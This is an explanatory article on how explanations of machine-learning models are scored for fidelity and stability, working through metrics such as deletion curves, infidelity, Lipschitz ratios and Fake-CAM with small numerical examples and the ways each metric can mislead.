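# Metrics for Explanations Beyond Fidelity and Stability, and the Failures They Expose

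## What explanations are and how fidelity and stability are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that aims to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A modern model computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a bank's software turned down a particular customer. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation, which is a short, readable account of a single output. Different methods often explain the same output differently, so researchers also need ways to score explanations.

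Most scores measure one of two properties. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the model stays fixed. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar of XAI researchers, Stumpf, Teso and Daly put these two checks before any user study, arguing that an explanation should be technically sound before anyone tests it on people. Explanations that pass both checks can still mislead, so researchers keep proposing further metrics.

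### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

A simple lending model might score applicants by doubling their income and subtracting their debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and grant a loan at 8 or above. Someone who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and gets no loan. A *feature attribution* explains the 5 by giving each input feature (here income and debt) a number for its share in that prediction. A *counterfactual explanation*, or *counterfactual*, is a changed version of the application for which the model gives the desired output.

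*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two best-known attribution methods, which works on any classifier without access to its internals. LIME divides an input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of an image, and makes altered copies by removing random subsets of them. It records the model's output for each copy, then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are labelled atheism.

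SHAP, the other, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in expected output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order:

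$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *v(S)* is the expected output given only the features in *S*, and the fraction gives every order of adding features equal weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three desired properties. One property, local accuracy, requires the base value plus all the attributions to equal the model's output exactly. For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £20,000, the lending model's base value is 6. The rejected applicant's income then contributes −2 and the debt +1, and 6 − 2 + 1 equals the model's output of 5.

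Computing *v(S)* involves a modelling choice, because most models cannot run with inputs missing and something has to stand in for the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common options: a fixed reference value, random draws from reference data, or an average over cases that share the features already revealed. The last two agree in general only when the features are independent, and features such as income and debt rarely are. Nearly every fidelity metric needs the same kind of stand-in, called the *baseline value*, to replace each feature that a test "removes".

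Counterfactuals avoid this machinery. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to explain an automated decision to the person it affects without disclosing the model's inner workings. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The toy lender gives the same result, since the score at £45,000 is 9 − 1 = 8. They wanted the smallest change that flips the decision, the "closest possible world", but did not prescribe how to measure closeness, and the measure can change which counterfactual is closest. If distance is the sum of all changes in pounds, the closest counterfactual is the £15,000 rise in income. If it is straight-line distance, the closest one raises income to £42,000 and cuts debt to £4,000. Wachter and colleagues thought that several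 different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the nearest one alone.

*Validity* is whether the model gives the counterfactual the desired output, and *proximity* is the distance between the counterfactual and the original input. Validity is about as close as counterfactuals come to a fidelity check, and checking it takes one query to the model. For measures other than validity, Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for choosing any single one. Most standard fidelity formulas are for attributions.

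### How researchers score fidelity

The standard metrics share one basic move: change the input, watch the output, and compare the result with the explanation.

LIME's explanation is itself a small model, *g*, so the natural test is how well *g* reproduces the original model *f* near the input *x*. LIME fits *g* by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors. Dividing that sum by the weighted spread of the model's own outputs gives the surrogate R²:

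$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2}$$

The sums run over the altered copies *z*, and *z′* records which parts are switched on in each copy. The weight *π* shrinks with distance from *x*, and *f̄* is the weighted mean output. A score of 1 means *g* matches the model exactly on the sampled copies, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. The metric measures accuracy only in the sampled neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind, since a model that is highly nonlinear near an input may have no faithful linear explanation there.

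Deletion and insertion curves test the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both for image classifiers. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. With *n* features, and *x*ₖ for the input after *k* removals, the area under the curve is

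$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}$$

A low area is good because it means the output dropped sharply as soon as the supposedly important features were removed. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features from the most important down. It uses the same formula for the area, but a high area is good.

For example, let *f* = 2*a* + *b* + 0*c*, with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline value of 0. Deleting in the order *a*, *b*, *c* gives outputs 3, 1, 0, 0 and an area of (2 + 0.5 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.83. The reverse order gives 3, 3, 2, 0 and an area of (3 + 2.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.17. The first order scores better, as it should, because *a* matters most and *c* has no effect. Inserting in the order *a*, *b*, *c* gives 0, 2, 3, 3 and an area of 2.17, and the reverse order gives 0.83. The areas are swapped because inserting features in one order produces the same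 inputs as deleting them in the opposite order.

On real images, the insertion and deletion curves no longer mirror each other, because Petsiuk and colleagues used different baseline values for them. For insertion, they added pixels to a blurred copy of the image, since a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier fills in small blurred patches from their surroundings. The two curves also favour different attributions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps that single out a few decisive regions score better on deletion, while diffuse maps that bring in secondary evidence early score better on insertion. A finer grid improved the deletion area of the paper's own method from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

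For text, the usual pair is comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, score *rationales*: the snippets of a text that supposedly support the model's answer. With *m(x)ⱼ* for the probability that the model gives its predicted class *j*, and *r* for the rationale,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

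Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the rationale should lower the predicted probability. Sufficiency should be low, because the rationale alone should recover most of that probability. In the three-feature model, using its output in place of a probability, the rationale {*a*} scores 2 on comprehensiveness and 1 on sufficiency. The rationale {*a*, *b*} scores 3 and 0, the best possible on both. The rationale {*a*, *b*, *c*} gets the same scores, even though it selects the whole input and so explains nothing.

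None of the metrics for rankings and rationales looks at the size of the attributions. Infidelity does. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines it as

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where *I* is a random perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from each feature. The first term is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and the second is the drop that the model shows. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them. It rewards attributions that get the amount of change right, and lower is better.

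Faithfulness correlation asks for less. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, set high faithfulness alongside low sensitivity and low complexity as the criteria for a good attribution. Their faithfulness score takes many random subsets *S* of a fixed size, sets the features in each to the baseline value, and correlates two quantities across the subsets:

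$$\text{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Bigr)$$

This score is higher when the subsets with more credit produce larger drops. A score of 1 is perfect, and −1 means the relationship is exactly reversed.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes such metrics in one common form with three parts: a rule for generating altered inputs, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a rule for combining the results. Most criteria combine by taking a mean, as infidelity does, and others take a correlation. That last part sounds like bookkeeping, but it changes which explanations pass. Here are three attributions for the same three-feature model, with perturbations that remove one feature at a time:

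| Attribution to (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), correct | 0.83 | 2.17 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1), credits the unused *c* | 0.83 | 2.17 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 2), backwards | 2.17 | 0.83 | −1 | 2.67 |

All four metrics detect the backwards attribution. Only infidelity detects the flaw in the middle one, which gives a feature the model does not use a third as much credit as the feature it relies on most. Deletion and insertion miss it because they use only the ranking, which is correct. The correlation misses it because adding a constant to every attribution does not change the correlation when all the subsets have the same size. A metric misses a failure when a bad explanation scores as well as a good one, as when the whole-input rationale ties with {*a*, *b*}.

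Infidelity can also mislead, because the attribution (2, 1, 7) would get a perfect score if the random perturbations never touched *c*. All of these metrics can require running the model on *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike its training data. Its outputs on those inputs may be weak evidence of how it treats real cases.

### How researchers score stability

Stability metrics do not compare the explanation with the model's output. They move the input a little and measure how far the explanation moves. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposed the local Lipschitz ratio, named after a standard mathematical bound on how fast a function can change:

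$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The tester searches the neighbourhood of *x* for the input with the largest ratio of change in explanation to distance from *x*. The lower this ratio, the more stable the explanation. No fixed threshold applies because what counts as reasonable depends on the application, and the paper uses the values only to compare methods.

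Max-sensitivity, from the same paper as infidelity, drops the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

A good max-sensitivity score means that the explanation stays close to the original everywhere within a fixed radius *r* of the input. The other formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, which can give very different results in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the model is a single ReLU unit and the explanation is its gradient (the slope of the output at the input), the explanation is 0 just below zero and 1 just above. Inputs at −0.001 and +0.001 then have explanations that differ by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500. If the inputs are a thousand times closer together, the ratio is 500,000. The ratio grows without limit as the inputs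 approach zero, whereas max-sensitivity stays at 1. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* prefers max-sensitivity because it stays bounded and random sampling estimates it reliably.

Some instability is legitimate. For *f* = 2*a* + *b* + 0*c*, the gradient is (2, 1, 0) at every input, so it scores 0 on both metrics. An attribution that credits each feature with its contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is (2*a*, *b*, 0), which changes whenever *a* does, and its Lipschitz ratio is 2. Both explanations describe the model exactly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* acknowledges that a good explanation may naturally have some sensitivity. It proposes reducing sensitivity only in ways that also lower infidelity, and shows that this is possible. Low sensitivity alone is too easy to achieve, since an explanation that never changed would score 0.

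A user can also make some explanations more stable by adding noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. For both, the paper proves that the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2*σ*, where *σ* sets the amount of noise. Doubling *σ* halves this bound, which does not depend on the number of features. So when one method is more stable than another, part of the difference may come from how much noise each one uses.

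### Where the effort has gone, and what the words mean

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of evaluation metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of metrics that run without human participants. They reviewed 1,459 articles, kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Fidelity is the most frequent concern by a good margin, with 18 groups targeting it directly and 3 more in part. Six address what the review calls continuity, which covers stability and resistance to deliberate manipulation. Only two concern whether a method gives the same explanation when someone reruns it or changes its settings.

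The counts of sources are more lopsided still. Seventy-five of them propose some version of removing features in order of importance and watching the output, the family that includes deletion, insertion and comprehensiveness. Nineteen compare explanations of neighbouring inputs. Eight of the 41 groups rest on a single source each. Effort has also followed the type of explanation: 25 groups suit feature attributions, while the literature documents only two for explanations in ordinary language. (These figures count original proposals, so they do not show how often anyone uses a metric.)

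Dembinsky and colleagues find no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity, despite the many metrics for it, and few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score. Because the seventy-five fidelity metrics are variations on one operation, they are also likely to miss the same failures.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes the comparison harder. In a seminar talk reported by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed evaluation properties across 160 publications, many of them synonyms or overlapping ideas.

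The first is "plausibility". DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale plausible when people find it agreeable, whether or not the model relied on it. Stefanowski calls a counterfactual plausible when it lies in a region where real data are dense. A changed loan application can be plausible in the second sense but not the first if it resembles thousands in the lender's files and still strikes a loan officer as absurd advice. Dembinsky and colleagues define plausibility by human expectations but include under it a test that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct real inputs. From here on, *plausibility* means how closely a counterfactual resembles real data, and *judged plausibility* means how plausible people rate an explanation to be.

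"Robustness" is the second. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* both use it for stability under small changes of input, as does *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), which describes unstable explanations as lacking robustness. Other researchers use it for an explanation that still holds with a new random seed or a retrained model, which is a different test with different results. Here, *stability* refers only to small changes of input with the model fixed. *Robustness* means that an explanation still holds after a stated change to the input, the random seed or the model. If the lender retrains its model next year and £45,000 is no longer enough to get the loan, the advice was valid when the applicant received it but not robust to retraining.

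## How fidelity scores mislead and the metrics built to correct them

Deletion, comprehensiveness and the other removal tests are based on the premise that if a model relies on a feature, removing that feature will change the output. When the tester removes a feature and the output changes, they conclude that the model must have relied on it.

Removing a feature the model relies on may change nothing if another feature carries the same information. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a good salary or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the approval in place, so a test that removes one feature at a time scores both as irrelevant. Images often contain such duplication. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where a classifier gets the right answer from the highlighted part of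 an image and also from everything outside it. The deletion metric gives that highlighting a poor score, although the highlighted part is real evidence.

Inserting baseline values can also change the output by creating an off-distribution input, which is a separate effect from losing information. Blacking out a third of a photograph's pixels removes information but also makes the image unusual, and the tester can't tell from the drop in the output which of these caused it.

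Even the size of the drop in a model's output can mislead. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines detectors of faked images. The best detectors give fakes a probability close to 1, which leaves their deletion curves little room to differ, and a first deletion analysis ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other metric. The paper then switched to removing one patch at a time from an 8×8 grid and correlating how much credit the explanation gave each patch with how much its removal changed the output, using ranks for both. Ranks do not depend on the scale of the output, but removing one patch at a time still cannot detect evidence that appears in two patches.

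### How the baseline value changes the result

Take *f* = 2*a* + *b* at the input (0, 1), where the output is 1.

| Baseline value | Output after removing *a* | Output after removing *b* | Feature with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *b* |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | *a* |

With a baseline of 0, removing *a* does nothing because *a* is already 0, so only *b* seems to matter. With a baseline of 0.5, removing *a* moves the output by 1 and removing *b* moves it by 0.5, so *a* matters twice as much. Both results are valid, because a feature's importance depends on the alternative it is compared with, and the baseline sets that alternative. Zero is often an odd choice. If a loan applicant has no debt, setting the debt to zero changes nothing in the application, so the measured effect of having no debt is zero even if it helped the applicant.

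In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved that the choice of baseline affects which attribution method scores best, even for linear models. When the baseline is zero, removing a feature subtracts its weight times its value from the output, so methods that rank features by that product, such as gradient × input, get the best deletion score. When the tester adds random noise to the feature instead, the change in output depends on the feature's weight and not its value, so the plain gradient is optimal. For a linear model that gives *a* and *b* weights of 2 and 1, at the input (0, 1), gradient × input scores the features 0 and 1, while the gradient scores them 2 and 1, so the two methods rank them in opposite orders.

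Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their eleven baselines included random noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favoured a particular method.

Insertion rankings were much steadier, but for a bad reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from altered images that were far off-distribution, which Picard and colleagues measured by each image's distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values, so it favours whichever method brings the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score comes from fairly normal images, so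 deletion is better in this respect, though it is still sensitive to the baseline.

One response is to average scores over several baselines, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This stops anyone from picking the baseline that gives the best scores, but if the best method differs between baselines, the average hides that.

Picard and colleagues instead looked for a better baseline, one that removes information while keeping the image familiar to the model. They found that existing baselines that did better at one did worse at the other. With most of them, the model confidently predicted a class even when the whole image consisted of baseline values. They propose a baseline image that an optimiser adjusts until the activations feeding the model's last layer are close to zero, which is as near as that model gets to an empty input. This improves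 the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Each model also needs its own image, and the optimiser may not find the best one.

### Separating lost information from strangeness

A random attribution has no connection with the model's evidence, so a good removal test should score real attributions well above random ones. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, ran this check on four image classifiers. They rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average real method and a random choice of pixels:

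| How the test changes pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Replaces them with the mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Paints in realistic content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Replacing pixels with the mean colour barely separated real attributions from random ones on VGG and AlexNet. Random changes could flip a prediction while most of the picture was still visible. Some of the new predictions under the usual perturbations were absurd, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". On the three convolutional networks (all but ViT-B/16), SmoothGrad ranked first under the usual perturbations. Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because changing its scattered pixels disrupts a picture more than changing a compact patch does.

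The best-known early remedy was ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which dates from 2019. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, such images should no longer be unfamiliar to it. But the retraining takes a lot of compute, and Singh and colleagues point out that ROAR can't score a single explanation, only a method over a whole dataset. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raise what seems the more serious objection in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They argue that the retrained model is no longer the one anybody wanted to explain, and that it can learn to use evidence the original ignored.

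ROAD, "remove and debias", avoids ROAR's retraining and reduces the information that leaks through the shape of the removed area. For example, a classifier can use the outline of a removed dog to identify it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion still rank explanation methods differently.

Cohen and colleagues' realistic edits, the last row of the table, leave the model alone and try to keep the input natural:

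1. Choose an image whose second most probable class is one that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can draw recognisably.
2. Mask the 10% of patches that the attribution ranks highest.
3. Have the generator fill the gap, with the name of the second most probable class as its prompt.
4. Run the classifier on the edited image. The attribution scores zero unless the prediction switches to that second class.
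5. If it does switch, run the attribution method again for the new class. The score is the share of its top pixels that lie in the edited area or in areas that already supported that class.
6. Repeat with larger masks, up to 50% of the image, and average over many images.

Because the test requires one particular class, a switch to "jigsaw puzzle" does not count. Of the four tests, this one showed the widest gap over random attributions on the convolutional networks, although the gap with blurring was slightly wider on ViT-B/16. The procedure is slow, and the generator could draw only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough for use with ResNet-50 and VGG. The fifth step also relies on the attribution method under test to check its own result.

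Picard and colleagues raise a further problem for any test that uses a generator. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the scene. The prediction stays the same, so the correct attribution fails the test. Cohen and colleagues' prompt pushes the generator towards a different class, but the generator can still put the snow back.

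They also ran a user study with 22 participants, using images where their metric and a standard one favoured different attributions. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new metric favoured. This is evidence that people found those maps more plausible, but it is little evidence of fidelity, since a correct explanation of the husky classifier ought to look wrong to people.

### Explanations that keep too much

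Class activation mapping (CAM) explains an image classifier with a heat map, which is a weighted sum of the patterns detected by one of the network's late layers. Variants such as Grad-CAM and Score-CAM set the weights differently. Researchers often score these maps by Average Drop. They multiply the image by the heat map, so that regions with low heat-map values fade out, and record the percentage by which the model's confidence falls. Average Increase is the share of images for which the confidence rises.

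*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tests these scores with a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, which assigns 0 to the top-left pixel and 1 to every other pixel. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM's Average Drop for the VGG-16 network was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method. Its Average Increase was 45.5%, compared with 24.8%. Across six networks, it had the best Average Drop on all six and the best Average Increase on four. Removing one corner pixel barely changes the image, so the network's confidence hardly falls, and the tiny random change raises it nearly half the time.

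In Poppi and colleagues' results, Fake-CAM came last on deletion for all six networks and last on insertion for five, because a map that is flat almost everywhere contains no useful ranking. These results are narrower than Mumuni and Mumuni's claim that Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods "on existing metrics". Fake-CAM exposes a flaw in scores that reward keeping the output intact but don't penalize keeping the whole input. The same flaw let the whole-input rationale tie with {*a*, *b*}.

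Poppi and colleagues' remedy combines Average Drop with two other scores, one measuring the total credit in the map and one checking that the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. They take the harmonic mean of the three, which is close to zero if any of them is. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scores 0.01 and Score-CAM scores 81.66. Fake-CAM's low score is due entirely to the penalty on total credit, since it gets a perfect 100 for consistency.

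Insertion and deletion have a milder form of the same weakness. Singh and colleagues compare two masks for one image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. One mask highlights about 25% of the image and the other highlights 89%. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and both have a deletion score of 0.118, so neither metric penalises the larger mask for highlighting an extra 64% of the image.

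Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), the metric they propose, charges for area directly. A threshold, here 0.5, splits the heat map into a highlighted part *H* and the rest *R*. The tester finds the model's accuracy when it receives only *H* and when it receives only *R*. Then, within *H*, the tester reveals pixels in order of credit and averages the accuracy along the way, and does the same while deleting them in that order. With *q* for accuracy and *A* for those two averages,

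$$\text{MSI}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(q(H)-q(R)\bigr)+\bigl(A_{\text{reveal}}-A_{\text{delete}}\bigr)\Bigr]-\frac{|H|}{|H|+|R|}$$

The last term is the share of the image that *H* covers. The smaller mask gets 0.864 − 0.247 = 0.617, and the larger gets 0.868 − 0.887 = −0.019.

The part of the formula that measures the model's behaviour is nearly equal for the two masks, so the difference comes almost entirely from the area penalty. This is the right result for a single digit on noise. But if a classifier uses the whole picture to classify a landscape, its correct explanation would get a low score, and there is no justification for treating one per cent of the image as equal to exactly one point of accuracy. Singh and colleagues also choose the threshold that gives the highest MSI, which makes the score less independent than it looks. If *H* and *R* each suffice for the right answer, the first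 difference is zero and the score cannot exceed 0.5, so MSI only partly solves the duplication problem they set out to fix. The model also still has to run on masked images.

When testing attributions for language models, how much text is kept can affect the score more than which text is kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better on both. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how much of the model's original output is preserved. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132. The six established methods kept between 8 and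 21 words, and none scored above 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power *α*, chosen so that the average score equals a target *π*:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here *m* is the number of words and *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 1.26. With *π* = 0.42, the first method gets *α* = 2 and the second *α* = 1, which makes their scores identical. The ranking of the words never changes. The tester repeats this for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

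After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. Comprehensiveness improved less. On Llama, random attributions still beat three of the seven established methods, and on Mistral they beat two and tied with a third. Huang and Chan found that attribution methods beat random ones only for *π* above about 0.5. They could not tell whether this was because the models need more context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. Their test also blanks out words inside the model, which may produce inputs unlike any natural text.

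All of these scores become weaker evidence once someone builds an explanation method to maximise them. Singh and colleagues trained a method to optimise an objective modelled on MSI, and it scored 0.582 on their digit dataset, where the best rival scored 0.128. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a method directly on the area under the insertion curve and reported that it also did well on metrics outside its training objective, which is the right thing to check. Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can greatly inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing a model's predictions or its explanations on ordinary test inputs.

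### When the model relies on background noise

An explanation can be entirely faithful to a model that has learned the wrong thing. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that detect disease in chickens from barn recordings. If the fans are louder in the barns with sick birds, a classifier may learn to rely on fan noise, and an explanation that highlights that noise will get a high fidelity score. The explanation describes the model accurately, but a farmer could easily take it as evidence about the birds.

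Their metric therefore asks whether several models agree, and whether they agree on something that happens at a particular moment. They train four classifiers of different designs and compute an attribution for each over the recording's spectrogram, a chart of sound energy by time and frequency. They keep only the highest-scoring cells and count how many models select each one. Then they slide each model's selection along the time axis by a random amount and count again. The ratio of chance agreement to observed agreement is

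$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\text{average number of agreed cells after random shifts}+1}{\text{number of agreed cells before shifting}+1}$$

A steady hum fills the whole recording, so shifting it changes nothing and the ratio is 1. A cough that occupies a fraction *ρ* of the recording, and that all *K* models pick out, gives a ratio of about *ρ*ᴷ⁻¹. With four models and a cough lasting a tenth of the recording, the ratio is about 0.001. The reliability score is 1 minus the ratio. Models can agree on a sound that has little effect on their answers, so the tester also removes the agreed cells and measures how far each model's confidence falls.

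In a controlled trial, Madabushi and colleagues added high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy birds. The ratio stayed close to 1 for 81 of the 121 unhealthy recordings, correctly flagging the noise. It also stayed close to 1 for 19 of the 139 healthy recordings. Removing the agreed cells lowered the models' confidence by an average of 0.45 to 0.85 in the flagged unhealthy recordings, compared with at most 0.16 in the healthy ones. The explanations based on noise would therefore have scored highest on fidelity alone.

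The test missed 40 of the 121 contaminated recordings, and its assumption about time can fail in either direction. It would count the sound of a gate as reliable if the gate slammed in every barn with sick birds, and it would mistake a continuous wheeze for a fan. The shifting step needs data with a time axis, and the method needs several models of similar accuracy, though it takes far less computation than ROAR. Reliability also differs from fidelity, since a correct explanation of one unusual model will get a low reliability score if the other three work differently.

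### Why overlap with a marked region is no substitute

An alternative to removal tests, which have many problems, is to have an expert mark the relevant part of each image and check whether the explanation highlights it. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that overlap more with the marked region also have higher fidelity. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour, and radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one classifier normally and another with an extra objective that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. Neither classifier used the outlines in training.

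| Measure | Normal training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Scans whose highest-scoring pixel is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of total credit inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved. Among the fidelity metrics, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and a test that removes whole regions at a time did not change. A clear gain in overlap can therefore come without a consistent gain in fidelity. The study does not establish that fidelity fell, because the fidelity differences are no larger than the variation between patient groups, and it used one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed.

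Both classifiers identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, yet Grad-CAM placed less than 6% of the credit inside the tumour outlines. That could mean that Grad-CAM explains these classifiers badly, or that the classifiers use something other than the tumour. Earlier work on the same dataset found that the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside it, such as the surrounding anatomy and which slice of the brain the scan shows. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is true. If the classifiers do use those cues, a heat map centred on the tumour would satisfy a radiologist but misdescribe the model.

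## How stability scores mislead and what robustness of local explanations requires

The argument for scoring stability is that a model treats similar inputs alike and an explanation describes how the model treats an input, so similar inputs should get similar explanations. By this reasoning, if two near-identical loan applicants get very different explanations, at least one is probably wrong.

Both premises can fail, because some models treat similar inputs very differently and some explanations contain no information about the model. The argument also implies only that correct explanations of a smooth model will be stable, not that stable explanations are correct.

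### Two cases that the Lipschitz ratio gets wrong

Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income *a* and savings *b* from 0 to 1, uses the lower rating as the score, *f* = min(*a*, *b*), and refuses anyone who scores below 0.6. For an applicant with a savings rating of 0.5, only income affects the score while *a* is below 0.5, and only savings affect it once *a* is above 0.5. An explanation that correctly gives the model's slopes therefore jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at *a* = 0.5. Between *a* = 0.49 and *a* = 0.51, the explanation changes by √2 and the input by 0.02, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 71, which is a very poor stability score.

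Suppose someone explains every application with the attribution (3, 3). This explanation never changes, so its Lipschitz ratio is 0, a perfect stability score, even though it can be produced without looking at the model.

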